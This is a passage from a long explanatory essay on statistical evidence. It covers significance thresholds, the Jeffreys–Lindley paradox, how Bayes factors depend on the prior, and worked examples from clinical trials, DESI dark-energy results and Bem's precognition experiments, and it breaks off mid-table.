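The argument is a stronger case against 0.05 than for 0.005. A low ceiling on the Bayes factor proves that the evidence is weak, but the evidence may be weak even when the ceiling is high, because the actual Bayes factor may be far below it. Berger and Sellke made this point themselves in 1987. The prior odds matter too. The psychologist Richard Morey pointed out that with the prior odds of 1 to 10 considered in the proposal for a new effect, even a Bayes factor of 26 gives posterior odds of only 2.6 to 1.

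A second argument for the change counts false discoveries and needs no Bayes factor. Suppose that researchers test 1,100 possible effects, of which 100 are real, and detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time:

| Threshold and sample size | Real effects found | False discoveries | Share of discoveries that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, original samples | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 0.005, original samples | 50 | 5 | 9% |
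| 0.005, samples 70% larger | 80 | 5 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removes nine-tenths of the false discoveries, but researchers must either recruit many more participants or miss half of the real effects. These figures apply only to honest testing, since a researcher who p-hacks can aim for 0.005 too, though it takes more effort.

### Objections to the lower threshold

In *Why significance testers should reject the argument to “redefine statistical significance”* (2017), Mayo objected mainly to the reasoning behind the figure of 26, which compares an effect of zero with effects 2.8 standard errors from zero. Someone who gets a z of 2.8 and rejects the null does not conclude that the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, only that it exceeds 0.84, the usual 97.5 per cent lower limit. She also argued that the argument for a stricter threshold begs the question, since it criticises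 significance tests for failing to match a Bayesian calculation that their users never accepted. Finally, she warned that when a company's product is tested for harm, a stricter threshold makes the harm easier to miss.

Her first point is right about what a rejection means, but it does not raise the upper bound. Replacing 2.8 with any other symmetric alternative makes the Bayes factor smaller. The charge of begging the question is stronger against posterior probabilities than against the figure of 6.8 for p = 0.05, because that figure is a likelihood ratio between zero and the best-fitting value and requires no probability for either. A strict follower of Neyman can still refuse to read it as a measure of evidence, but then has no grounds for reading the p-value as one.

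Mayo also quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who argued that anyone who adopts Jeffreys's lump of prior probability on the null should also adopt his standard of proof, which was to prefer whichever hypothesis was more probable after the data. Senn thought that 1 in 20 seemed a reasonable standard partly because people had smooth priors in mind, and that keeping it after adding the lump counts the preference for simplicity twice. This is a fair warning against expecting a p-value and a posterior probability to share a cut-off, but a 29 per cent probability for the null is still a poor basis for announcing a discovery.

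A larger group (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) rejected any universal threshold in *Justify your alpha*, and proposed that researchers should explain every design choice, including the significance level. This revives Neyman and Pearson's original advice to weigh the two kinds of error for each problem. For instance, a team screening cheap drug candidates may tolerate many false alarms, but one about to change a national treatment guideline should not.

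The 2018 proposal and the reply to it disagreed less than their titles suggest. In *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV*, Wagenmakers and Gronau quote the 88 researchers who wrote the reply as agreeing that single p-values close to 0.05 never provide strong evidence against the null. They also quote the proposal's concession that the right threshold depends on the prior odds, how serious each type of error is, and other factors that vary between fields. The 88 researchers did object that the range of 14 to 26 holds only for point nulls and two-sided tests. Wagenmakers and Gronau answered that researchers nearly always use p-values this way.

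The remaining disagreement is over whether researchers should justify a significance level for each study or use a fixed default. Justifying the level is better in principle, but it requires judgements about costs and prior odds that many researchers have never made, and an author who chooses the level after seeing the data can justify almost anything. A fixed level of 0.005 is easier to enforce but will be wrong for some problems.

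### Ten years of dispute

Others wanted no threshold at all. In 2019 Ronald Wasserstein, the ASA's executive director, and two co-authors wrote an editorial for a special issue of one of its journals, telling researchers to stop using the words "statistically significant". Many readers took this for official ASA policy, and Karen Kafadar, the association's president, appointed a task force to deal with the confusion. In 2021 the task force called p-values and significance tests, when properly applied and interpreted, "important tools that should not be abandoned".

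In *Thoughts on the American Statistical Association President's Task Force Statement* (2021), the statistician Andrew Gelman disagreed with much of the task force's statement. He did not think the association's 2016 statement should count as official policy either, because views in the profession differ so widely.

The old arguments resumed on the tenth anniversary of the ASA's statement on p-values. Matthews wrote that a p-value cannot be used to judge whether a result is a fluke, since its calculation assumes that it is. Mayo replied in *Comments on “The ASA p-value statement 10 years on”* (2026) that every proof by contradiction assumes the claim it refutes. She is right that the assumption is no obstacle. But a contradiction is impossible, whereas a p-value of 0.05 is merely uncommon under the null, and the ceilings show that it can be nearly as uncommon under the alternatives. Mayo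 also defended thresholds, arguing that a claim has not been tested unless some results, specified in advance, would count against it. This supports having a threshold but does not establish where it should be.

*Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science* (Carlin, 2026) gives examples of the harm caused by treating 0.05 as a dividing line. A trial of simvastatin found 1.1 more ventilator-free days with the drug than with placebo (p = 0.21), and the investigators concluded that the drug did not improve outcomes. Yet the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.6 to 2.8 days, included the 2.6-day benefit that the trial was designed to detect. In another example, a journal editor insisted on a third decimal place so that a p-value of 0.054 would clearly miss significance. By the formula of Sellke and colleagues, the upper bound on BF10 is 2.3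 at 0.054 and only 2.5 at 0.049.

Matthews says the 0.005 threshold is by far the most widely cited of the recent reform proposals. Benjamin told him there is now good evidence that results below 0.005 replicate substantially more often than those that merely reach 0.05. David Spiegelhalter, a former president of the Royal Statistical Society, said he did not think the whole issue was so important. Wasserstein believed the statement had made journal editors more careful. The American Statistical Association's *What Does This Number Represent?* puts its readership at 888,273 views.

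Practice has changed less than one might infer from that number. Carlin cites a survey in which the share of biomedical articles reporting p-values in the full text rose from 5.2 per cent in 1990 to 53.3 per cent in 2025. Since 1998, between 94 and 98 per cent of the articles that report p-values have included at least one p-value of 0.05 or less. The share with at least one of 0.005 or less has grown to 62.5 per cent of full texts. But the median number of p-values per article also rose, from two to seven, which gives each article more chances to contain a small one.

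## Why can a significant result support the null in a large sample?

If the p-value stays at 0.05 while the sample grows, the Bayes factor eventually favours the null, and its support for the null grows without limit. Statisticians call this conflict between the two measures the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. A p-value does, however, limit how strongly the Bayes factor can count against the null.

### The conflict in numbers

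In a simple example, n measurements come from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. The null hypothesis is that the mean of that distribution is zero. The alternative gives the mean a normal prior centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. This is called a unit-information prior because it contains as much information about the mean as a single measurement.

If the null is true, the sample mean a varies around zero with variance σ²/n. Under the alternative the true mean varies as well, and the two variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n). With z for the distance of a from zero in standard errors, the two densities are

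p(a | H0) = [1 / (σ√(2π/n))] × exp(−z²/2)

p(a | H1) = [1 / (σ√(2π(1 + 1/n)))] × exp(−z² / (2(n + 1)))

Dividing the first by the second gives

BF01 = √(1 + n) × exp[−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)]

Now hold the p-value at 0.05, so that z is always 1.96:

| Observations | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | BF01 | Probability of the null at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 37% |
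| 100 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 15 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 147 | 99.3% |

The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the same z corresponds to a smaller effect. All four results are equally unusual under the null, but the alternative predicts them less well as the sample grows. An effect makes the data more probable than the null does only if it is closer to the estimate than zero is, that is, between zero and twice the estimate. The alternative puts 15 per cent of its weight in that interval with 100 observations, but only 1.6 per cent with 10,000. Most of the remaining weight is on effects that would have been obvious in a sample that large. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, for instance, would have given a z of about 20.

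I. J. Good made the same point without a prior, after Deborah Mayo asked him how to convince a naive student that a p-value of 0.01 is weaker evidence in a larger sample. Wagenmakers and Ly work through his answer. The student names any specific rival to a fair coin, such as a 0.57 chance of heads. Good then picks a sample so large that a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a proportion of heads much nearer to 0.5 than to 0.57. In 16,700 tosses, 8,517 heads (51 per cent) give a p-value just below 0.01, but that result is about 10⁵¹ times as probable with a fair coin as with the student's rival. The argument shows that, for a given p-value, fewer and fewer rivals fit the data better than a fair coin as the sample grows. It does not prove that the coin is fair, because a 0.51 chance of heads makes this result 28 times as probable as a fair coin does.

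### What Jeffreys knew and what Lindley added

Jeffreys considered this behaviour a merit of his tests. An estimate of exactly zero should support the null more strongly in a larger sample, and if it does, it takes a larger z to bring the Bayes factor back to 1.

His objection to fixed multiples of the standard error follows from this, and Wagenmakers and Ly trace it through 16 articles and two books published between 1935 and 1957. In one of the 1936 articles he considered a coefficient fitted by least squares and found that the data favour neither hypothesis when z² equals the natural logarithm of 2n/π:

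| Observations | Break-even ratio of estimate to standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.54 |
| 10,000 | 2.96 |
| 100,000 | 3.33 |

A researcher with 100,000 observations who accepts every coefficient above two standard errors will therefore accept some that the data have made less probable.

Jeffreys's example was the anomaly in the motion of Venus that he later discussed with Fisher. The planet's node, the point where its orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's, seemed to move faster than Einstein's law of gravitation predicted. The discrepancy was 3.5 standard errors, based on 12,319 observations. Jeffreys put the probability of a chance deviation that large at 0.0004, but according to Wagenmakers and Ly, his Bayes factor was about 6 in favour of the null. He wrote in 1937 that this was the only case he had met in which the two criteria would lead to different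 decisions.

The formula behind Jeffreys's 1936 table does not give that result. For 12,319 observations, the break-even ratio is 3.0, and at 3.5 standard errors K is 0.19, or about 5 to 1 in favour of a real anomaly. K reaches 6 only if the alternative hypothesis spreads the possible anomaly over a range about 30 times wider. Jeffreys cited the accuracy of the observations as well as their number, so he may have used such a range. If so, his conclusion depended as much on the width of his prior as on the sample size. He told Fisher that there was "not much to spare".

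Dennis Lindley gave the conflict its name in a 1957 article called "A statistical paradox". He showed that a result can be significant at the 5 per cent level and still leave the null with a posterior probability of 95 per cent, even if its prior probability was quite small. Under the unit-information prior and even prior odds, this takes about 16,800 observations. If the null starts at 10 per cent, it takes about 1.4 million. Lindley concluded that significance at the 5 per cent level does not mean the same in a small sample as in a large one.

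Lindley credited Jeffreys with noticing the difference first, but thought he had not emphasised it. He later wrote that the paradox had been "erroneously associated with my name". Wagenmakers and Ly argue that Jeffreys did emphasise the difference in theory, but agree that he did not in practice, since he kept assuring readers that the two methods would rarely lead to opposite decisions. Jeffreys compared a p-value of 0.05 with a K of 1, because each was the decision threshold in its own method, whereas Lindley compared the p-value with the probability of the null.

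### Estimating a Bayes factor from a published p-value

The formula for BF01 also gives readers a quick way to reinterpret published results. Except in very small samples, BF01 under a unit-information prior is close to √n × exp(−z²/2). For p-values up to 0.10, the exponential is roughly three times the p-value. At 0.05, for example, it is 0.147. This gives

BF01 ≈ 3p√n

Aust and colleagues present this rule as the simplest form of what they call Jeffreys's approximate Bayes factor. With a p-value of 0.01 and 50 observations, it gives a Bayes factor of 0.21, or 4.7 to 1 against the null. With the same p-value but 10,000 observations, it gives 3 to 1 in favour of the null. Their fuller formula, which centres the prior on the null value, gives 3.7 to 1 against the null in the smaller sample and 3.6 to 1 in favour of it in the larger one. The short rule gives stronger evidence against the null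 in small samples because it centres the prior on the estimate, and so uses the data twice. It is also less accurate at very small p-values, and at 0.001 it exaggerates the evidence against the null by about half.

The approximation holds only if the estimate is roughly normally distributed and the prior is smooth and wide compared with the standard error. Any other parameters must either be orthogonal to the tested one or have vague priors. The p-value must not include a correction for multiple comparisons, because the formula recovers z from it. The sample size n must be the effective sample size, which in a comparison of two equal groups is a quarter of the total number of participants.

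Aust and colleagues tested the approximation by applying the general formula to 704 published t-tests and comparing the results with the default Bayes factors, using the same Cauchy prior for both. The error exceeded Jeffreys's margin of a factor of 3 only in very small samples. The approximation also tracked the Bayes factors for 39 published comparisons of proportions, under two different Bayesian tests. These checks show that a reader can estimate a default Bayes factor from a p-value and a sample size, but not that the default prior suited the 704 studies.

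Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Jeffreys's Approximate Objective Bayes Factor*, extended the formula to tests of several parameters at once and applied it to 71,126 results from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials. Of these results, 30,790 were significant at the 5 per cent level:

| Strength of evidence among the significant results | Share |
|---|---|
| No stronger than anecdotal against the null (BF10 below 3) | 35.5% (estimate) |
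| Favours the null (BF01 above 1) | 13% (4,088 results) |
| Favours the null by more than 3 to 1 | 1.6% (487 results) |

They counted the 487 results as instances of the paradox and found them mostly in large samples. One trial tested whether a training programme for primary-care staff lowered blood glucose in patients with diabetes. It had a p-value of 0.01 and a BF01 of 3, a combination that requires about 6,800 observations by their formula. Jeffreys expected opposite decisions to be very rare, and conflicts of this size make up only 0.7 per cent of all the results.

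The counts would be lower under Aust and colleagues' definitions. For comparisons of two groups, Velidi and colleagues took n to be the total number of participants. When the groups are equal, this doubles BF01, which is equivalent to using a prior twice as wide. Some trials also reported a p-value only as below 0.05, and the calculation treated it as exactly 0.05, which understates the evidence against the null.

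Velidi and colleagues call the 4,088 results candidate type I errors, meaning false rejections of a true null. They argue that the share of all findings that are significant at a given alpha but favour the null stays close to that alpha, as the share of false rejections would. But even if all 71,126 nulls were true, a 5 per cent test should reject only about 3,560 of them, and many are presumably false, given that 43 per cent of the results were significant. Some of the 4,088 are therefore likely to be real effects that are small compared with those expected under the prior. The list is a reasonable guide to which trials to repeat, but a poor estimate of the number of false rejections.

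### Does dark energy change over time?

Cosmologists have a similar conflict over whether dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, is constant. The standard model, ΛCDM, assumes it is. A rival model with two extra parameters lets it change over time. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures the history of the expansion from the spacing of galaxies. The DESI collaboration combined its second data release with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and reported a 3.1σ preference for changing dark energy, which is a p-value of about 0.002. With supernovae added, the reported preference is between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue, according to the review *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026).

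Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, computed the Bayes factor for the same comparison, using the collaboration's own prior ranges. DESI and the microwave background together favoured constant dark energy by 1.8 to 1. The best-fitting values of the two extra parameters make the data about 500 times as probable as constant dark energy does, but averaging over the whole prior lowers this by a factor of about 900, because most of the values the prior allows fit badly. The result depends on the size of the prior range relative to the precision of the data, and not directly on the number of observations. Ong and colleagues therefore discuss the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox in a companion paper, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026).

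Odds of 1.8 to 1 for constant dark energy would be worth no more than a bare mention on Jeffreys's scale, and small changes to the analysis reverse them. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) cites an analysis in which another standard treatment of the microwave data gives about 1.6 to 1 for changing dark energy. Halving both prior ranges would also reverse the odds, because it would multiply the Bayes factor for change by four, provided the shorter ranges still contained the values that fit. The Bayes factor therefore undermines the claim of a discovery at 3.1σ but is not evidence that dark energy is constant. The results are much the same for more flexible models of dark energy. *Reconstructing dark energy with fewer assumptions* (2026) finds deviations from a constant of about 1.5σ to 2σ when it includes DESI data, while its Bayes factors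 generally favour the standard model.

The supernova data complicate the case because neither statistic corrects for errors in the measurements. With one catalogue, DES-SN5YR, the significance was 4.2σ and the Bayes factor was 28 to 1 for changing dark energy, so the two methods agreed. After astronomers recalibrated the catalogue, the Bayes factor was 1.35 to 1 for constant dark energy. Ong and colleagues found that, if dark energy is constant, the old catalogue disagreed with DESI by 2.95σ and the new one by only 1.96σ. The extra parameters had been fitting a mismatch between the two sets of measurements. Such errors matter more under either method when the data are precise, because even a small bias can equal many standard errors.

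### Is the p-value at fault, or the prior?

Fisher believed that a correctly calculated p-value needs no further adjustment for sample size, because the calculation already makes "full allowance for the size of the sample". If evidence means support for one hypothesis over another, the paradox refutes him, and Good's coin example does so even without a prior. If a p-value measures only conflict with the null, Fisher's position holds, because results with the same p-value are equally unusual under the null at every sample size. But a researcher who reports that a drug works is making a claim about the alternative, so the reader needs the sample size too.

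The conflict also arises within Bayesian inference. Wagenmakers and Ly construct three t-tests in which a Bayesian who assumes that an effect exists would always give odds of 48 to 1 that it is positive. When the same Bayesian tests whether there is any effect, the evidence is 2 to 1 in favor with 20 observations, neutral with 82, and 2 to 1 against with 332. It is consistent to conclude that the effect is probably absent, but almost certainly positive if present. The one-sided p-value behaves like the probability of the wrong sign, so much of the paradox comes from using evidence about an effect's direction to decide whether the effect exists.

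Critics of Jeffreys blame his prior. José Bernardo objected that the method wrongly accepts the null whenever the true effect is about as small as the standard error. He is right about a single sample. If the true effect is 0.02 standard deviations, a study with 10,000 observations will typically favour the null. The error disappears as the sample grows. With a million observations, the same effect gives a z of about 20 and overwhelming evidence against the null. Whether an exact zero deserves half the prior probability is a separate dispute.

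A more practical complaint is that the prior under the alternative was too wide. The unit-information prior gives 92 per cent of its weight to effects larger than 0.1 standard deviations, and few people recruit 10,000 participants to look for effects that a much smaller study would find. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, a z of 1.96 with 10,000 observations gives a BF10 of 1.2, which no longer supports the null. For this reason, Maurice Bartlett suggested in 1957 that the prior should narrow as the planned sample grows.

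Wagenmakers and Ly answer that researchers also collect large samples because data are cheap or the topic is important, and that someone who narrows the prior after seeing a small estimate can protect any alternative from refutation. If the prior always narrows in proportion to the standard error, the null can never gain strong support. These are good reasons to fix the prior's width before seeing the data, but not to fix it at one standard deviation in every study. The narrower prior that the critics propose can remove the support for the null, but it cannot raise BF10 above the ceiling of 2.1 for such priors.

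### Does the conflict need an exact null?

Lindley thought that the paradox required a lump of prior probability on a single value. Wagenmakers and Ly dispute this. They replace the exact null with a narrow normal distribution around zero, which stands for a sceptic who expects an effect close to zero but not exactly zero. If g₀ and g₁ are the variances of the effect under the sceptic's hypothesis and the alternative, measured in units of σ², then

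BF01 = √[(1 + ng₁)/(1 + ng₀)] × exp[−(g₁ − g₀)nz² / (2(1 + ng₀)(1 + ng₁))]

With g₀ at zero and g₁ at 1, this is the earlier formula. With g₀ at 0.01, the sceptic expects effects of around 0.1 standard deviations or less. For a z of 1.96, the two versions compare as follows:

| Observations | BF01, exact null | BF01, narrow null |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 9.8 |
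| 1,000,000 | 147 | 10 |

Even without an exact null, the Bayes factor still shifts towards the sceptic as the sample grows. But its support for the sceptic now cannot exceed √(g₁/g₀), the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 10 here.

Wagenmakers and Ly conclude that the conflict remains in kind, though not in degree. The numbers still disagree, but the conclusions they support conflict much less. With a million observations, the estimated effect is 0.002 standard deviations. The significance test rejects an effect of exactly zero, and the Bayes factor favours effects close to zero over effects of ordinary size. A person can accept both conclusions and believe that the effect is real but tiny. A frequentist who tested whether the effect was smaller than 0.1 would not reject that hypothesis either. The sharp form of the paradox, in which one method rejects the hypothesis that the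 other supports, requires a null of exactly zero.

### Should alpha fall as the sample grows?

Followers of Neyman and Pearson can avoid most of the conflict by lowering alpha in large samples, as Egon Pearson accepted in 1953. Jeffreys had given a reason for doing so in the 1930s. If the null is true in half of all cases, and the real effects in the others follow the prior, then rejecting the null whenever K is below 1 gives the fewest mistakes of both kinds together. Under the unit-information prior, that rule amounts to the following significance levels:

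| Observations | Break-even z | Equivalent alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.0002 |

With 10,000 observations, a real effect of 0.1 standard deviations is ten standard errors from zero. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3.04 cuts false rejections from 5 per cent to 0.24 per cent, and the test still almost never misses the effect. Wagenmakers and Ly therefore describe the paradox as a disagreement that can arise between two frequentists. One fixes alpha and minimises missed effects, while the other minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates. In a large enough sample, the first will reject a null that the second keeps.

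The 0.005 threshold proposed in 2018 does not solve this problem, because it still corresponds to a fixed number of standard errors whatever the sample size. With a million observations, a result with a p-value of 0.005 favours the null by 19 to 1 under the unit-information prior. Wagenmakers and Ly suspect that Jeffreys would have had reservations about the proposal.

A frequentist who lowers alpha as the sample grows still has to choose a prior, however. The probability of missing an effect depends on its size, so minimising the total number of errors requires weights on the possible sizes, and those weights act as a prior. The table above is right only for someone who thinks effects of around one standard deviation are plausible and has no special reason to care about very small ones. Investigators monitoring a vaccine given to millions of people may collect a huge sample because even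 a very small increase in a serious side effect would matter. With an alpha of 0.0002, they could miss the harm they are looking for.

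## How much does a Bayes factor depend on the prior?

With enough data, people who start from quite different priors reach nearly the same estimate of an effect. But one person's Bayes factor can still be many times another's, however much data they collect.

### Why more data do not remove the prior's influence

Suppose that 100 measurements have a mean 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.012. The standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation of a single measurement. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is zero, and the alternative gives it a normal prior centred on zero. BF10 then depends only on z and on how wide the prior is compared with the standard error:

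| Prior standard deviation, in standard errors | The same, in standard deviations of one measurement | Estimated effect if there is one, in standard errors | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 3.4 |
| 2.3 | 0.23 | 2.10 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.48 | 2.2 |
| 22.6 | 2.26 | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.50 | 0.023 |

Among these priors, BF10 is largest, at 5.5, when the prior standard deviation is √(z² − 1), or 2.3 standard errors. When the prior standard deviation exceeds about 23 standard errors, the same data favour the null. Widening the prior from 10 to 1,000 standard errors changes the estimate by only 1 per cent but reduces BF10 almost a hundredfold.

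The reason lies in Bayes' theorem. If L(θ) is the likelihood and f(θ) the prior density under the alternative, the posterior density is

posterior(θ) = L(θ) f(θ) / ∫ L(θ) f(θ) dθ

A wide prior has almost the same height, f(a), at every value of θ close to the estimate a, and the likelihood is negligible elsewhere. In the formula for the posterior density, f(a) therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. The marginal likelihood is the denominator alone, about f(a) × ∫ L(θ) dθ, so f(a) remains. Making the prior ten times wider makes it ten times lower and divides BF10 by ten, whether the study has 100 observations or a million. In *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, Hu and McEwen (2026) also write that the prior's influence usually "washes out" in estimation but does not in model comparison.

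A tenfold change in the prior's width matters more when the null is true than when there is a real effect. Evidence for a real effect grows so fast with sample size that the change soon makes no difference to the conclusion. Support for a true null grows only with the square root of the sample size, so changing the prior's width tenfold changes the Bayes factor as much as changing the amount of data a hundredfold.

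### Bartlett's limit and Lovric's theorem

In 1957 Maurice Bartlett pointed out what happens if the prior keeps getting wider while the data stay the same. For a wide normal prior with standard deviation τ, and an estimate with standard error s,

BF01 ≈ (τ/s) × exp(−z²/2)

When the prior is wide, the Bayes factor in favour of the null grows in proportion to τ, the prior standard deviation, without limit. This is why Jeffreys would not use an infinitely wide prior for the parameter under test. With a z of 2.5 and a prior standard deviation of a million standard errors, the Bayes factor favours the null by 44,000 to 1. A very wide prior usually does little harm in estimation, but in testing it puts most of the alternative's probability on enormous effects.

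Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, located the point at which the verdict changes. If z is more than 1 in either direction, there is exactly one prior width at which BF10 equals 1. Writing k for τ²/s², the width satisfies

(1 + k) × ln(1 + k) = z²k

The Bayes factor favours the alternative if the prior is narrower than a certain width, and the null if it is wider. That width is 6.4 standard errors for a z of 1.96, 22.6 for a z of 2.5 and 90 for a z of 3. Any result that is significant at the 5 per cent level can therefore be evidence for an effect or for the null, depending on the prior.

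Much of this follows from earlier results. A very narrow prior makes the alternative almost identical to the null, so BF10 starts at 1. If z is above 1, BF10 rises at first as the prior widens, then eventually falls toward zero (Bartlett's limit), so it must cross 1 on the way down. Lovric adds that it crosses only once and gives an equation for the prior width at which this happens. Readers can use the equation to see how much the prior width in a published analysis would have to change before the Bayes factor favored the other hypothesis.

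Lovric argues that the reversal is worse than ordinary sensitivity to the prior because it changes the direction of the evidence, not just its strength. In one of the examples, with a z of 2.0 and 50 observations, a prior standard deviation of 0.8 gives a BF01 of 0.83, and one of 1.5 gives 1.47. These values are on opposite sides of 1, but Jeffreys would have called neither worth more than a bare mention, so two analysts who reported them would hardly disagree. A reversal from strong evidence for one hypothesis to strong evidence for the other is much harder to produce in a small sample. With a z of 2.5 and 100 observations, support of 10 to 1 for the null requires a prior standard deviation 23 times the standard deviation of a single measurement, which would be hard to defend.

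The choice of prior can change the Bayes factor more when the sample is large. With 5,000 observations and a z of 1.96, Lovric gets a BF01 of 0.62 from a prior standard deviation of 0.05, 7.3 from one of 0.707 and 20.7 from one of 2. Depending on the subject, a researcher could defend either of the first two priors, yet the second gives a BF01 about 12 times as large as the first.

### Bem's experiments on precognition

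In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, as evidence that people can sense future events. In the first, 100 participants guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or right of a screen. For erotic pictures they were right 53.1 per cent of the time, which gives a t of 2.51 and a two-sided p-value of 0.014. Bem also reported that people recalled words better if they rehearsed them after the memory test. He found significant results in eight of the nine experiments, using one-sided tests.

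His paper appeared in a leading journal and used ordinary methods. In *A Skeptical Eye on Psi*, Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2016) count it among the main causes of psychology's crisis of confidence. They reason that if standard methods can prove the impossible, something is wrong with the methods.

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) replied to Bem in the same journal with *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. They objected that he had partly explored his data before testing them. They also gave precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ for illustration. They chose such a low figure partly because someone who could foresee 53.1 per cent of outcomes at roulette would have nearly an even chance of turning 100 euros into a million, yet casinos stay in business.

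This prior probability does not enter the Bayes factor. To compute the Bayes factor, they used the default t-test with Jeffreys's Cauchy prior of width 1, because they "did not feel qualified" to make more specific assumptions about the size of the effect. Of ten tests from the nine experiments, one gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave only anecdotal evidence either way. They reported that the conclusion held for a wide range of other priors.

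Bem replied with two statisticians, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* (2011). They argued that the alternative hypothesis was unrealistic because the Cauchy prior gives 57 per cent of its weight to effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more. Typical effects in psychology are between 0.2 and 0.3, and earlier studies of telepathy had averaged about 0.18. Bem, Utts and Johnson therefore used a normal prior centred on zero that gives 90 per cent of its weight to effects below 0.5 in either direction.

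| Experiment | Participants | BF10, Cauchy prior of width 1 | BF10, Bem and colleagues' normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 97 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 99 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 150 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 200 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 50 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| Product | | 0.632 | 13,669 |

In a single experiment, the change of prior raises BF10 by a factor of about 3, roughly the margin of error Jeffreys thought harmless. Multiplying nine such factors gives a combined factor of more than 20,000. A Cauchy prior narrow enough to keep 90 per cent of its weight below 0.5 still gives a product of 1,964, so the Cauchy distribution's heavy tails are not responsible. Bem and colleagues complained that the earlier check of other priors had included only wide ones.

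Bem, Utts and Johnson were right about the default prior. Nobody expects effect sizes above 0.8 in experiments like these, and using a default instead of choosing a prior did not make the analysis neutral. But their own prior was almost as favourable to precognition as a normal prior centred on zero could be. Its standard deviation was about 0.3, or 3 standard errors in the first experiment, where the value most favourable to precognition is about 2.3 standard errors. Even so, the Bayes factor from that experiment is only about 5 to 1 for precognition.

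Multiplying the nine Bayes factors was a more serious problem than the choice of prior. Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey, who also reanalysed the data in 2011, showed why with four simulated experiments, each with 100 observations and a true effect of 0.2. Under the default prior, the product of the four Bayes factors favoured the null by more than 10 to 1, but pooling the observations gave 54 to 1 for an effect. Multiplication treats each experiment as having an unrelated effect drawn from the whole prior. It therefore penalises the alternative for its vague prior in every experiment, and does not count agreement between the experiments as evidence for it. If the experiments share a single effect, the posterior distribution from one should be the prior for the next.

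Bem's nine experiments have a combined z of 6.66. If they all measure the same effect in about 1,050 people, a rough calculation gives a pooled BF10 of about 100 million with the wide Cauchy prior and about 350 million with Bem and colleagues' prior. The choice of prior still changes the result by a factor of about 3, but only once instead of once per experiment. *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their Data*, a blog post that attributes the original finding to the default prior, also reports a pooled Bayes factor of many millions in favor of precognition.

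Rouder and Morey got much smaller Bayes factors because they did not pool all the results. They kept Jeffreys's width of 1 but allowed only effects in the predicted direction. They separated the results by type of picture or word, added null results that Bem had left out of his summary, and dropped three experiments in which they thought precognition did not predict a clear direction. BF10 was 1.57 for erotic material, 3.23 for neutral material and about 40 for other emotional material. By their reasoning, someone who began with odds of a million to one against precognition should still hold odds of 25,000 to one against it.

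The width of the prior therefore explains the difference between 0.632 and 13,669. The results in the millions depend on the assumption of a common effect, and the result of 40 depends on which data are included. A Bayes factor of 100 million compares precognition with pure chance. It does not show that people can see the future, because an experimenter who analyses the data in several ways and reports the best result can produce a departure from chance without any precognition. No choice of prior for the effect size corrects for this selective reporting.

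Wagenmakers's group responded with *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, a rebuttal that clarified the original analysis and argued that its conclusions still held. The group never submitted the rebuttal to a journal.

### Is the default test prejudiced against small effects?

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn made a more general complaint in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* (2015). He argued that the default test in effect compares a zero effect with a fairly big one, so it tends to favour zero when the true effect is small. In simulations of studies with a 50 per cent chance of reaching significance, the test wrongly supported the null about 5 per cent of the time when the true effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and about five times as often when it was 0.28.

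His main example was an experiment on Facebook, in which showing users pictures of friends who had voted increased voting by 0.39 per cent. The p-value was 0.02, but the default Bayes factor favoured no effect by 35 to 1. A normal prior centred on zero could have given at most 3.9 to 1 in favour of an effect. The choice of prior can therefore change the Bayes factor more than 130-fold in this case, though the evidence for an effect is modest at best.

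*All about that "bias, bias, bias" (it's no trouble)* (2015) answered that the pattern looks strange only at first. As the sample grows, a small effect favours the null slightly more for a while, and then begins to favour the alternative. Suppose that the observed effect is always exactly 0.1 standard deviations and the alternative has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.707:

| Observations | BF01 |
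|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 4.4 |
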